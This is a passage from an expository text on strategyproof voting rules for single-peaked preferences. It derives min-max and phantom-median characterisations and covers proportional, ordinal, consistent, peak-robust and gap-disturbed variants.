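If the rule is also tops-only, the option set has no gaps. Suppose it contained outcomes on both sides of 5 but not 5 itself, although 5 is available. One single-peaked preference with peak 5 ranks every outcome below 5 ahead of every outcome above 5, and another does the opposite. A voter would get an outcome below 5 with the first preference and one above 5 with the second. But both preferences have the same peak, so a tops-only rule must give the same outcome for both.

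The option set also includes its endpoints. If it consisted of everything from 2 up to but not including 4, a voter with peak 4 would have no best outcome in it. Whatever outcome he got by voting honestly, he could get one closer to 4 by casting a different ballot.

The option set is therefore a closed interval [α, β]. A voter with peak p gets p if it lies in the interval, α if p is below it, and β if p is above it. This is the point of the interval nearest his peak, and there are two ways to write it:

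min{β, max{p, α}} = med{p, α, β}.

The left-hand side is the min–max formula for a single voter, with a_∅ = β and a_{1} = α. This settles the theorem for n = 1. (If the scale has no lowest or highest outcome, α may be minus infinity and β plus infinity.)

As the voter moves his ballot up the scale, the outcome stays at α until the ballot reaches α, moves with the ballot up to β, and then stays at β. Border and Jordan compare this to a voter who carries the outcome along the line and then hands it to another voter or to a phantom. A small change in one ballot therefore moves the outcome by the same amount or not at all. The average of three peaks moves by a third of the change, which also shows that it is not strategyproof.

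Border and Jordan also conclude that, on the whole real line, the only uncompromising rules whose outcomes are differentiable everywhere are dictatorships and rules that always choose the same outcome. This is because a graph of the outcome against one voter's ballot has a corner, where it is not differentiable, at α if α is finite and at β if β is finite, unless α = β and the graph is flat.

### From one voter to two

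Now let there be two voters on the scale from 0 to 10, and take any strategyproof and tops-only rule. Fix voter 1's peak at p₁. Voter 2 then faces an option set [α, β], whose endpoints may depend on p₁. Writing them as α(p₁) and β(p₁), the outcome is

min{β(p₁), max{p₂, α(p₁)}}.

The next step is to find out how the endpoints depend on p₁. If voter 2 reports 0, the outcome is the lower endpoint, α(p₁). With voter 2's ballot fixed at 0, the rule is a strategyproof and tops-only rule for voter 1 alone. The one-voter result applies, so α(p₁) must be the point of some fixed interval nearest to p₁. Call the ends of that interval a_N and a_{2}:

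α(p₁) = min{a_{2}, max{p₁, a_N}}.

The labels match the earlier meaning of the parameters. When voter 2 reports 0, the outcome is a_N if voter 1 also reports 0, and a_{2} if voter 1 reports 10.

If voter 2 reports 10 instead, the outcome is the upper endpoint, and the same reasoning gives

β(p₁) = min{a_∅, max{p₁, a_{1}}}.

Substituting both expressions into the formula for the outcome gives

min{a_∅, max{p₁, a_{1}}, max{p₂, min{a_{2}, max{p₁, a_N}}}}.

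The last term has a minimum inside a maximum. For any three numbers, max{X, min{Y, Z}} equals min{max{X, Y}, max{X, Z}}, so the last term is the smaller of max{p₂, a_{2}} and max{p₁, p₂, a_N}. The outcome is therefore

min{a_∅, max{p₁, a_{1}}, max{p₂, a_{2}}, max{p₁, p₂, a_N}},

which is the min–max formula for two voters. The parameters are in the required order because strategyproof tops-only rules are monotone. Moving a voter from 10 to 0 cannot raise the outcome, so a_N is at most a_{1} and a_{2}, and both of these are at most a_∅.

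For the parameters a_∅ = 10, a_{1} = 4, a_{2} = 6 and a_N = 0, voter 2 has the following option sets.

| Voter 1's peak | α(p₁) | β(p₁) | What voter 2 can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Everything from 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | Everything from 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Only 5 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | Everything from 6 to 9 |

Each endpoint is either a parameter or voter 1's peak. In the second row, voter 2 can move the outcome down as far as 2, which is voter 1's peak, or up as far as 4, which is a parameter.

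### Any number of voters

A third voter doubles the number of parameters. With his peak p₃ fixed, the other two face a strategyproof and tops-only two-voter rule, which has four parameters by the result just proved. These may depend on p₃. The parameter for voter 1, for instance, is the outcome when voter 1 reports 0, voter 2 reports 10 and voter 3 reports p₃. The first two ballots in that profile are fixed, so the outcome follows a one-voter rule as p₃ varies. The parameter is therefore

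min{a_{1}, max{p₃, a_{1,3}}}

for two constants a_{1} and a_{1,3}. The other three parameters split in the same way, which gives eight constants, one for each group that the three voters can form, counting the empty group. In the two-voter formula, the term for voter 1 was the larger of p₁ and his parameter. By the same identity as before, it becomes the smaller of max{p₁, a_{1}} and max{p₁, p₃, a_{1,3}}. After the same substitution in all four terms, the outcome is the smallest of eight results, as the min–max formula requires.

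The same argument extends the result from n voters to n+1, so the theorem holds for any number of voters. Moulin's published proof left out many details, which Weymark supplied. When the scale has no ends, he replaces the ballots 0 and 10 with ever lower and ever higher ballots. The proof doesn't depend on distances or on there being an outcome between any two others, so it works for grades and for sets of numbers with gaps.

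The extreme profiles that Jennings and colleagues use also give a proof without induction. For any uncompromising and monotone rule on a scale with two ends, we read the parameters off the extreme profiles as before. Let x be the outcome at some ordinary profile, and call the voters with peaks below x the low voters. Moving every ballot to an end of the scale, as Jennings and colleagues do, shows that the parameter of the low voters is at least x and that the parameter of the voters with peaks at or below x is at most x.

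It remains to check that the min–max formula also gives x. Three kinds of group can occur:

- A group with a member above x has a result above x.
- A group with no member above x but at least one at x has a result of at least x.
- A group made up only of low voters, or of nobody, has a parameter at least as large as that of all the low voters together, and so at least x.

No result is below x, and the result for the group of everyone at or below x is exactly x, so the formula and the rule agree at every profile.

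### What the tops-only assumption does

For strategyproof rules, tops-only amounts to a restriction on outcomes, though it appears to be one on ballots. Weymark proves that a strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences is tops-only exactly when its range has no gaps, meaning that the rule can select every available outcome between any two it can select. If the available outcomes are 1, 2, 5 and 9, a range of 2 and 5 has no gap, whereas a range of 1 and 5 has a gap at 2.

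One direction applies the option-set argument to all the voters at once. Suppose a strategyproof rule can select 4 and 6 but nothing in between, although 5 is available. If every voter has peak 5 and prefers 4 to 6, then 4 is everyone's best outcome in the range, so the rule must select it, for the same reason that a strategyproof onto rule must be unanimous. If every voter has peak 5 but prefers 6 to 4, the rule must select 6. The peaks are the same in both cases, so the rule is not tops-only.

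The other direction is harder, because voters might submit full preferences and the rule might use any part of them. Weymark first shows that if voter 1 keeps the same favourite x in the range but changes how he ranks the other outcomes, voter 2's option set (the outcomes that voter 2 can reach) does not change.

To see why, suppose that voter 2 could reach some y above x before the change but not after. He can reach x in both cases, since x must win if he shares voter 1's favourite. Let z be the highest outcome below y that he can reach after the change, so z is x or lies between x and y. Now give voter 2 a peak at y and let him prefer z to everything above y. The outcome is y before the change and z after it. Voter 1 prefers z to y, so when he holds his original preference he gains by reporting the new one. Exchanging the two preferences in this argument shows that no outcome can enter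 the option set either.

The rest of the proof is short for two voters and a range without gaps. Suppose voter 2's option set contains 4 and 6 but not 5, although the rule selects 5 at some other profile. Voter 1's favourite is in this set, so it is not between 4 and 6. Let it be 4 or lower; the other case is symmetric. Now suppose voter 2's favourite is 5. The outcome is 4 if he prefers 4 to 6, and 6 if he prefers 6 to 4. Voter 1 has the same option set in both cases, because voter 2's favourite is the same. That set contains 4, since 4 is the outcome in the first case. So when the outcome is 6, voter 1 could have obtained 4, which he prefers. This contradicts strategyproofness.

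Voter 2's option set therefore has no gaps, and his best outcome in it depends only on his peak. The set depends only on voter 1's peak, so the two peaks determine the outcome.

An onto rule can select any outcome, so its range has no gaps. Every strategyproof onto rule is therefore tops-only, and hence efficient. This makes onto, unanimous and efficient equivalent for strategyproof rules on the single-peaked domain. It is also why the theorems for efficient rules do not need tops-only as a separate assumption.

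#### Continuity and bossiness

Ching replaces tops-only with continuity, the requirement that small changes in preferences lead to small changes in the outcome. He proves that, for voters with continuous preferences, a strategyproof rule is continuous if and only if it is an augmented median, another form of the min–max rule.

Protopapas makes "small changes in preferences" precise by pairing each outcome with the one on the other side of the peak that the voter likes equally. If there is none, the partner is the far end of the scale. The distance between two preferences is the largest difference between the partners they assign to the same outcome.

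Min–max rules are continuous because moving one reported peak by some amount moves the outcome by at most that amount. A rule whose range has a gap is not continuous, because if preferences change gradually from ones that lead to an outcome below the gap to ones that lead to an outcome above it, the outcome has to jump at some point. In a majority vote between 0 and 10, for example, a voter with peak 5 may switch sides after a tiny change in how he compares the two ends, which changes the outcome if his vote is decisive.

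Berga and Moreno (2007), in *Strategic Requirements with Indifference*, give another substitute. They call a rule non-bossy if no voter can change the outcome to a different one he likes equally well. For continuous single-peaked preferences on an interval, they prove that a strategyproof rule is non-bossy exactly when its range has no gaps. If the rule can select only 4 or 6, a voter with peak 5 who likes both equally may be able to decide between them. Under a min–max rule he cannot, because a voter can never move the outcome from one side of his peak to the other.

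### Anonymous and efficient rules

The results for anonymous and efficient rules follow from the general theorem once we work out what each property requires of the parameters. Anonymity requires groups of the same size to have the same parameter, as the derivation of the phantom form showed. The min–max formula then becomes the median of the peaks and n+1 phantoms.

Efficiency restricts only the two extreme parameters, a_N and a_∅. If all voters have peak p, a min–max rule selects the median of p, a_N and a_∅. An efficient rule must select p, even when p is 0 or 10, so a_N must be 0 and a_∅ must be 10.

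These two values are also sufficient. With a_N = 0, the result for the group of all voters is the highest peak, so the outcome is no higher than that. With a_∅ = 10, the empty group's result is 10, and every other group's result is at least the peak of one of its members, so no group's result is below the lowest peak. The outcome therefore lies between the lowest and highest peaks, which makes it efficient.

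The other parameters do not matter for efficiency as long as they are in the right order. If the rule is also anonymous, the two extreme parameters are phantoms at 10 and 0, which cancel in the median, leaving n−1 phantoms.

### What happens without each assumption

Dropping any one of the assumptions lets in rules that the corresponding theorem excludes.

| Assumption dropped | A rule that then qualifies | Why the theorem excludes it |
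|---|---|---|
| Strategyproofness | The average of the peaks | It is tops-only, anonymous and efficient, but not a median of peaks and fixed phantoms |
| Tops-only | A majority vote between 0 and 10 | The outcome can differ when the peaks are the same |
| Anonymity | Voter 1's peak always wins | It is a min–max rule, but no set of phantoms produces it |
| Efficiency | The outcome is always 5 | It needs n+1 phantoms at 5, and n−1 are not enough |

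The majority vote adapts an example from Massó and Moreno de Barreda to the scale from 0 to 10. The rule selects 10 if more than half of the voters strictly prefer 10 to 0, and otherwise it selects 0. It is anonymous and strategyproof, because voting for the outcome one likes less can only help that outcome. But if three voters all have peak 5, the rule selects 0 or 10, depending on how they compare the two, although all three would prefer 5.

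Under the dictatorship in the third row, a group's parameter is 0 if it includes voter 1 and 10 otherwise. The result for the group containing only voter 1 is then p₁, and no other group's result is lower.

The theorems also assume that voters may hold every single-peaked preference, including lopsided ones. Border and Jordan show that another rule can be strategyproof if every voter likes outcomes equally far from his peak equally well. Their rule selects −1 if no peak is above 0, and +1 otherwise. Each peak then belongs to only one preference, so the rule is tops-only. A voter with a peak above 0 prefers +1, and his honest ballot guarantees it. A voter with a peak at or below 0 likes −1 at least as much as +1, and he cannot change the outcome from +1 to −1 by lying.

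This rule is strategyproof when preferences are symmetric, but it is not uncompromising. If all peaks are at 0, the outcome is −1, and a voter can change it to +1 by reporting 1, even though 0 and 1 are both above −1. If preferences can be asymmetric, a voter with peak 0 may prefer +1 to −1 and so have a reason to report 1. Border and Jordan prove that in the symmetric case, unanimous strategyproof rules must be uncompromising. Unanimity rules out the gap in the range, which the tops-only condition does not do when preferences are symmetric.

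### Groups of voters

A rule is group strategyproof if no group of voters can coordinate their reports so that every member gets an outcome they prefer. This is stronger than strategyproofness, which covers only groups of one, but Moulin noted that all of his rules satisfy it. The two requirements are equivalent on the single-peaked domain, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) also records, so the theorems can use either.

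The min–max formula shows why. Let x be the outcome when everyone is honest, and suppose that a group T misreports and lowers it to y. If every member of T prefers y to x, their true peaks must all be below x. With the false ballots, some group S has result y, so its parameter and all its members' reports are at or below y. Members of S outside T reported honestly, so their true peaks are also at or below y, while those in T have true peaks below x. With honest ballots, S would therefore have a result below x, so x could not have been the outcome.

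Now suppose T raises the outcome above x and all its members prefer the new outcome. Their true peaks must then all be above x. With the honest ballots, some group had x as its result, and everyone in that group has a peak at or below x. The group therefore contains nobody from T, so its result is still x and the outcome cannot rise above x.

Both arguments work even if some members of T are indifferent between the old outcome and the new one. Someone who likes a lower outcome at least as much as x must have a peak below x, and someone who likes a higher outcome at least as much as x must have a peak above x. So whenever a group moves the outcome by misreporting, at least one member is strictly worse off.

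The two-voter rule with parameters 4 and 6 gives 4 when the peaks are 2 and 9. Voter 2 wants a higher outcome but can get one only if voter 1 reports a number above 4. Voter 1 has no reason to do so, since any outcome above 4 is further from his peak.

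## Which further conditions fix the phantoms

An anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rule for n voters has n−1 phantoms, which the designer can put anywhere. If k voters report 10 and the rest report 0, the outcome is the kth lowest phantom, because the n−k zeros and the k lowest phantoms are the n smallest of the 2n−1 ballots and phantoms. A condition that fixes the outcome for every such split therefore fixes all the phantoms.

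### Majority rule

Suppose the number of voters is odd and the rule must always select the Condorcet winner. If two of five voters are at 10 and three are at 0, the winner is 0, so the two lowest phantoms must be at 0. If three are at 10 and two are at 0, the winner is 10, so the two highest phantoms must be at 10. In general, (n−1)/2 phantoms must be at each end. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, define the median rule with this placement of phantoms. The phantoms cancel in pairs, so the outcome is the median of the real peaks.

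With four voters, majority rule fixes only two of the three phantoms. The lowest must be at 0, because three voters at 0 outvote one at 10, and by symmetry the highest must be at 10. The middle phantom decides the outcome when two voters are at each end. Every vote between two outcomes is then a tie, so the middle phantom can be at any point c. The rule selects the point between the lower and upper medians that is nearest to c.

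Requiring the outcome to minimise the total distance to the peaks leaves the same phantom free. In the running example, with peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9, every outcome from 3 to 7 has a total distance of 11. Jennings and colleagues state that for an even electorate the minimising rules are exactly the medians of the peaks and one fixed number. This is true only among anonymous strategyproof rules, since always choosing the midpoint of the two middle peaks also minimises the total distance but is not strategyproof.

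### Proportionality

The median can ignore a large minority. In *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019) imagine a hundred voters who want to spend a whole budget on one project and ninety-nine who want to spend it all on another. The median gives the first project everything. They call a rule proportional if, whenever each voter wants the whole budget to go to a single project, though not necessarily the same one, each project's share of the budget equals its share of the voters.

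On the scale from 0 to 10, this means that the outcome is 10k/n when k voters report 10 and the others report 0. The kth lowest phantom must therefore be at 10k/n, so the phantoms are evenly spaced. This is the rule with the grading curve g(y) = y/10. For four voters, the phantoms are at 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and the outcome in the running example is 5. Phantoms at 0, 5 and 10 also give 5 in that example, but they don't give the same outcome as the evenly spaced phantoms when opinion is more lopsided.

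| Peaks | Lower median | Upper median | Phantoms 0, 5, 10 | Evenly spaced phantoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 7, 9 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5.25 |
| 1, 1, 2, 9 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In the second row, the evenly spaced rule selects 2.5 although three of the four voters prefer 2. With three or more voters, no rule can both be proportional and follow the majority, because the two conditions require different outcomes whenever one voter is at 10 and the rest are at 0.

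Freeman and colleagues assumed that the rule was anonymous and continuous. Jennings and colleagues showed that neither assumption is necessary for rules that use only peaks. Proportionality fixes the outcome for every set of extreme ballots, and these outcomes are the coalition parameters. The parameter for a group of s voters is 10(n−s)/n regardless of who is in the group, so the rule must be anonymous.

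This argument fails when preferences are symmetric, meaning that each voter likes outcomes equally far from his peak equally well, because some strategyproof rules are then not min–max rules. For symmetric preferences, Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *Strategyproof and Proportionally Fair Facility Location*, proved that the evenly spaced rule is the only one that is strategyproof, proportional and unanimous. They still did not need to assume anonymity. Unanimity is needed because a rule for four voters could, for example, round each peak to the nearest of 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 and then apply the evenly spaced rule. This rule is proportional, and it is strategyproof for symmetric preferences, but it selects 2.5 when all four peaks are at 3. It would not be strategyproof for asymmetric preferences, since a voter with peak 3 might prefer 5 to 2.5 and report 5.

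#### Guarantees for individuals and groups

Aziz and colleagues also consider a weaker fairness condition, under which the outcome for n voters is never further from any of them than 1−1/n of the scale. For four voters on a scale from 0 to 10, the limit is 7.5. If three voters are at 0 and one is at 10, the median is 0, which violates the condition because it is 10 away from the fourth voter.

An anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof rule meets the guarantee exactly when every phantom lies between 10/n and 10−10/n. With one voter at 10 and the rest at 0, the outcome is the lowest phantom, so that phantom must be at least 10/n. The mirror-image profile gives the upper limit. These limits are also sufficient. An outcome between them is close enough to every voter, and an outcome can lie beyond a limit only if all the peaks are beyond that same limit.

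A stronger guarantee gives larger groups more protection. If k of the n voters share a peak, the distance from that peak to the outcome must be at most a fraction 1−k/n of the scale's length. When k voters are at 10 and the others are at 0, the guarantee requires an outcome of at least 10k/n for the first group and at most 10k/n for the second. The outcome must therefore be exactly 10k/n, which is proportionality again, so the phantoms must be evenly spaced. Aziz and colleagues also extend the guarantee to voters whose peaks are close together but not identical, and the evenly spaced rule satisfies this version too.

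#### The link with the average

The evenly spaced rule gives the outcome that the average would give if everyone voted strategically. With peaks 2, 3 and 7, that strategic outcome was 3⅓. The evenly spaced phantoms for three voters are 3⅓ and 6⅔, and the median of 2, 3, 3⅓, 6⅔ and 7 is also 3⅓.

Aziz and colleagues prove that the same is true of any continuous rule that meets the guarantee for voters with a shared peak and whose outcome rises whenever a ballot does. If the strategic outcome were below the evenly spaced one, too many voters would want to raise it for it to stay there. Either one of them could still raise the outcome by raising his ballot, or all their ballots would already be at 10, and the guarantee would then require a higher outcome.

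Evenly spaced phantoms also keep the outcome close to the average of the honest peaks. In *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) studied how to estimate an average from the reports of people who each want the estimate close to their own value. Freeman and colleagues credit them with proving that, of all phantom placements, even spacing gives the smallest worst-case distance between the outcome and the average.

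In a similar result, Jennings and colleagues prove that if peaks are independent and equally likely to be anywhere on the scale, then among strategyproof rules, the evenly spaced rule has the smallest expected squared distance from the peaks. To see where the spacing comes from, suppose a phantom at c is the outcome because k peaks are above it and n−k are below. On average, the higher peaks are halfway between c and 10 and the lower ones halfway between 0 and c, so the expected average of all the peaks is c/2 + 5k/n. The expected squared distance is smallest when c equals this average, so c = 10k/n.

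The best phantoms depend on how welfare is measured. They lie at the ends when the planner minimises total distance and are spread out when the planner minimises squared distance. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013), in *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, construct the best generalised median voter scheme for maximising the sum of the voters' utilities.

### Ordinality

A phantom median rule doesn't use distances, but a phantom at 5 still makes the outcome depend on a particular point on the scale. A rule is ordinal if the outcome moves in the same way as the ballots whenever the scale is stretched by an increasing function that maps it onto itself.

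Suppose we replace each number x with x²/10. The peaks 2, 3, 7 and 9 become 0.4, 0.9, 4.9 and 8.1. The lower median moves from 3 to 0.9, as it should. With phantoms at 0, 5 and 10, the outcome was 5. It should move to 2.5, but the rule now selects 4.9.

Jennings and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule on a continuous scale is ordinal and not constant exactly when each of its coalition parameters is at one end of the scale and both ends occur. Stretching the scale doesn't move ballots of 0 and 10, so an ordinal rule's outcome for these ballots can't move either, and only 0 and 10 stay fixed under every stretch. If the rule is also anonymous, it selects the kth lowest peak for some fixed k. In the running example, the four possible rules select 2, 3, 7 and 9.

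On a finite scale, such as a list of grades, ordinality rules nothing out, because the only increasing function from the list onto itself leaves every grade in place. Jennings and colleagues have another condition that does restrict the parameters there, which is that the outcome must rise if every voter's peak rises. A rule with a parameter c strictly between the ends of the scale violates this condition. Let S be the group with that parameter. If the voters in S are at the bottom and the others are at c, the outcome is c. If those in S move up to c and the others move to the top, every peak has risen, but the outcome is still c.

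#### Why an even electorate forces a choice

When the number of voters is even, an anonymous ordinal rule has an odd number of phantoms, all at the ends, so one end has more than the other. The difference is smallest for the lower and upper medians, where it is one phantom.

Treating the two directions alike requires another condition, neutrality. Freeman and colleagues call a rule neutral if swapping the two projects on every ballot also swaps them in the outcome. On the scale from 0 to 10, replacing every peak p with 10−p must then replace the outcome x with 10−x. The phantoms must therefore be symmetric around 5, and since their number is odd, the middle one is at 5.

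With an even number of voters, no anonymous rule can be both ordinal and neutral, even if it is manipulable. Suppose half the voters are at 0 and half at 10. Reversing the scale gives the same ballots in a different order, so an anonymous and neutral rule must select 5, but an ordinal rule must select 0 or 10.

A neutral rule therefore depends on which point counts as the middle of the scale, and this can depend on the units. If a budget can range from 1 million to 100 million dollars, the middle is 50.5 million when equal steps are equal amounts of money, but 10 million when equal steps are equal percentage increases. A scale of four grades has no middle grade, so no rule is both anonymous and neutral when the number of voters is even.

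### Electorates of different sizes

A rule for four voters does not restrict the rule for five, so a designer could choose the phantoms separately for each number of voters. Consistency links these choices by requiring that if two separate groups would each select x, the combined group also selects x.

The rule that selects the second lowest peak is strategyproof for any fixed number of voters but not consistent. It selects 5 for two voters with peaks 3 and 5, and also for two voters with peaks 4 and 5. When the two groups are combined, the peaks are 3, 4, 5 and 5, and the rule selects 4 instead of the 5 that consistency requires.

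Jennings and colleagues prove that an anonymous strategyproof rule is consistent exactly when the same grading curve works for every number of voters. The curve gives the outcome for each share of voters who report 10 when the rest report 0. Under a consistent rule, only this share matters, because copying a group leaves its outcome unchanged. For example, a group with one voter at 10 and one at 0 has the same outcome as a group with two at each.

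Conversely, suppose two groups use the same curve and both select x. The outcome is at least y exactly when a large enough share of ballots is at or above y. In the combined group, this share lies between the two groups' shares, so it is large enough for every y up to x and too small for every y above x. The combined group therefore also selects x.

The evenly spaced rule is consistent, and its curve is a straight line from 0 to 10. The lower median and the upper median are each consistent if used for every electorate size. A rule with a middle phantom is consistent if the phantom is at the same point for every even electorate.

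Participation, a related condition, requires that nobody gets a better outcome by abstaining than by voting honestly. A quorum rule can violate it. Suppose a committee sets its budget at the lower median if at least four members vote, and otherwise keeps it at 5. If three members with peaks 2, 3 and 3 vote, a fourth with peak 5 does better by abstaining, because his vote would move the outcome from 5 to 3.

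Under a single grading curve, no voter does worse by joining. When a voter with peak p joins, the share of ballots at or above y does not fall for any y up to p, and does not rise for any y above p. The outcome can therefore move only towards p, and not past it. Participation does not require a single curve, though. The second-lowest-peak rule satisfies it, because a new voter either leaves the outcome unchanged or moves it towards his peak.

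Consistency still allows one voter to have a large effect. With fifty voters at 0 and fifty at 10, the lower median is 0, and one more voter at 10 moves it to 10. The same voter moves the evenly spaced rule's outcome only from 5 to about 5.05. Jennings and colleagues show that the curve must be continuous for a group's influence to vanish as the rest of the electorate is repeatedly copied.

### Peak-robust rules

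Nakada and Yoshimura look for conditions that lead to the median without assuming strategyproofness. They treat peaks as data and borrow two ideas from robust statistics: the outcome should not depend on information missing from the data, or on extreme observations. They assume a finite scale, an odd number of voters and no indifference between outcomes, and they allow a rule to select several outcomes.

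A voter's peak doesn't determine how they rank outcomes on opposite sides of it. A rule is peak-robust if no outcome it selects could lose a majority vote to one it doesn't select, under any single-peaked preferences with the reported peaks. Tail invariance requires the result to stay the same when the lowest and highest peaks change but the ordered list of peaks between them does not.

If a rule must select a single outcome, peak-robustness alone forces the median, which beats every other outcome however voters rank the outcomes other than their peaks. For rules that may select several outcomes, *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* proves that only the median satisfies efficiency, peak-robustness and tail invariance. According to the proof, a peak-robust rule that selects anything else must select the whole scale. Efficiency allows this only if there are peaks at both ends, and moving those peaks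 inwards would then violate tail invariance.

The last step fails with five or more voters. If the middle three of five peaks are 0, 5 and 10, the lowest peak must be 0 and the highest must be 10. A rule that selects the whole scale whenever the second-lowest peak is 0 and the second-highest is 10, and otherwise selects the median, meets all three conditions. Nakada and Yoshimura also discuss a stronger condition, that no selected outcome may lose to any other outcome, selected or not. A rule that meets this condition must select the median, even with five or more voters and without the other two conditions.

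They also weaken peak-robustness, so that a rule must add an outcome only if that outcome beats a selected one under all preferences with the reported peaks. This allows intervals that contain the median. In their second theorem, they add further conditions, including anonymity and monotonicity, and conclude that the interval must run between two fixed positions in the order of the peaks, such as the second lowest and the second highest. This is also not quite right for five voters, because the lower end could instead be the point nearest to 5 between the second and third lowest peaks, which amounts to a phantom at 5.

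Nakada and Yoshimura stress that neither peak-robustness nor strategyproofness implies the other in general. "The lowest peak wins" is strategyproof, but with peaks 2, 3 and 7 it selects 2, which loses to 3, so it is not peak-robust. With an even number of voters, any rule that selects one of the two middle peaks is peak-robust, however it chooses between them. One such rule has the outside chair pick the middle peak nearer to his own, and it is manipulable. Selecting the midpoint of the two middle peaks is also manipulable, and it is peak-robust because at least half the voters prefer the midpoint to any other outcome.

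## Gaps in the outcomes and changes in the permitted preferences

Sometimes a committee can choose only from part of the scale. A school board may have to either accept a building plan that costs 10 or reject it and spend 0, even if some members would prefer an amount in between. A member with peak 5 may prefer either outcome or like them equally, so the rule needs more information than the peaks, and Moulin's theorem for tops-only rules does not cover it.

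### Rules that skip outcomes

When a rule has gaps, each voter can report his favourite among the outcomes it can select. Suppose these are the numbers from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10. A voter with peak 5 who prefers 4 to 6 then reports 4. His preference over the available outcomes is single-peaked with peak 4, since outcomes get worse for him in both directions from there. Applying a min–max rule to these reports is therefore strategyproof if its parameters are available outcomes and nobody has two favourites. With peaks 2, 5, 7 and 9, the lower median of the reports is 4 or 6, whichever the second voter prefers.

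If every voter has a single favourite among the available outcomes, the only strategyproof rules are min–max rules. Weymark credits Barberà and Jackson (1994) with showing that a strategyproof rule then depends only on those favourites. Moulin's theorem, applied to the available outcomes alone, implies that such a rule is a min–max rule.

A voter with peak 5 who likes 4 and 6 equally has two favourites among the available outcomes, and the rule must decide which one to count. The simplest method is to always count the lower one. The choice may instead depend on another part of his own preference, such as whether he likes 3 better than 7. He has no reason to lie in either case, because counting 4 and counting 6 give him equally good outcomes whatever the others report.

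The tie-break can depend on other voters too, within limits. In a majority vote between 0 and 10 that ignores indifferent voters, the remaining voters may split evenly. The tie-break may then use anything the indifferent voters report, including their peaks, because they like both outcomes equally. It may also depend on which voters are on each side, since a voter who changes sides or claims to be indifferent gives the other side a majority.

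But the tie-break must not use any further detail from the ballots of voters who care about the result. Suppose a committee of two breaks a tie between 0 and 10 in favour of the outcome nearer to the average peak. One voter has peak 4 and prefers 0, and the other has peak 7 and prefers 10. The average is 5.5, so 10 wins. If the first voter reports peak 1, the average falls to 4 and 0 wins.

A voter can also gain by falsely claiming to be indifferent. Suppose four voters use the same majority vote, except that 0 wins automatically if two or more say they are indifferent. One voter prefers 0, two prefer 10 and one is indifferent, so 10 wins if all are truthful. If the voter who prefers 0 says he is indifferent, there are two claims of indifference and 0 wins.

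Barberà and Jackson's characterisation covers every strategyproof rule for single-peaked preferences, including rules with gaps in their outcomes, but Massó and Moreno de Barreda point out that it relies on a family of tie-breaks it does not fully describe. They give a complete description for a narrower set of preferences.

### When only distance matters

A resident voting on where to put a bus stop may care only about how far he has to walk, so his preference is symmetric. If all voters have symmetric preferences, each voter's peak determines his whole preference, so every rule is tops-only, even if its outcomes have gaps.

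Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that the strategyproof rules for symmetric preferences are exactly the min–max rules and the "disturbed" min–max rules. A disturbed rule first computes a min–max outcome x. If x is available, the rule selects it. If x falls in a gap between a and b, the rule selects whichever of a and b is nearer to x, and a tie-break decides if x is the midpoint. There may be several gaps, and the parameters of the min–max rule must be available.

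For example, take the median of three voters, with a gap between 4 and 6.

| Peaks | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 4.5, 9 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 2, 5.5, 9 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 5 | 4 or 6, depending on the tie-break |

The jump has to come at the midpoint. If the rule switched from 4 to 6 at 4.5, a median voter with peak 4.8 would get 6 although 4 is nearer to him, and he could get 4 by reporting 4.4.

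With the jump at 5, the median voter gets the nearest available outcome. A voter below the median can change the median only by raising it. If the outcome is at or above his peak, raising the median can only move the outcome further from his peak. The outcome can be below his peak only if his peak and the median are both in the lower half of the gap, and then 4 is already the nearest available outcome to him. The same argument, reversed, applies to voters above the median.

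The rule is not strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences. A median voter with peak 4.5 might prefer 6 to 4, and he could get 6 by reporting 5.5.

#### Ties at the midpoint

When the median is exactly 5, the median voter likes 4 and 6 equally, but other voters may prefer one to the other. The tie-break may depend on which peaks are below 5, at 5 and above 5, but not on their exact positions. For example, if moving a ballot from 2 to 1 changed the outcome from 6 to 4, a voter with peak 2 would report 1. The tie-break must also be monotone, so that raising a peak never changes the outcome from 6 to 4.

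An anonymous rule depends only on the number of peaks in each position. With three voters, four combinations put the median at 5, and Massó and Moreno de Barreda find six permitted tie-breaks. Each column below shows one tie-break.

| Peaks | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One below 5, two at 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| One below, one at, one above | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
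| All three at 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Two at 5, one above | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Monotonicity does not restrict the order of the two middle rows, because moving between them raises one peak and lowers another. It does rule out selecting 6 in the first row and 4 in the second. With peaks 2, 5 and 9, the voter at 9 would then report 5 to change the outcome from 4 to 6.

Majority vote between 0 and 10 also belongs to this class. For three voters with symmetric preferences, it is the median with one gap, from 0 to 10. If indifferent voters count as supporters of 0, the rule uses tie-break A, with 0 in place of 4.

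#### Choosing the gaps in advance

Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove a result that a designer can use when some outcomes are not feasible. The available outcomes can be any closed set, meaning a set that contains the endpoints of its gaps. A rule is strategyproof and efficient among the available outcomes exactly when it is a disturbed min–max rule whose range is that set.

In their illustration, rescaled here to run from 0 to 10, the available outcomes are 0, 1, every point from 2 to 8, and 9. The jumps come at 0.5, 1.5 and 8.5. For the median of three voters, each jump can have any of the six tie-breaks, so there are 6³ = 216 anonymous rules.

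If every outcome is available and the rule must be efficient, there are no gaps or jumps, so restricting preferences to symmetric ones adds no new rules.

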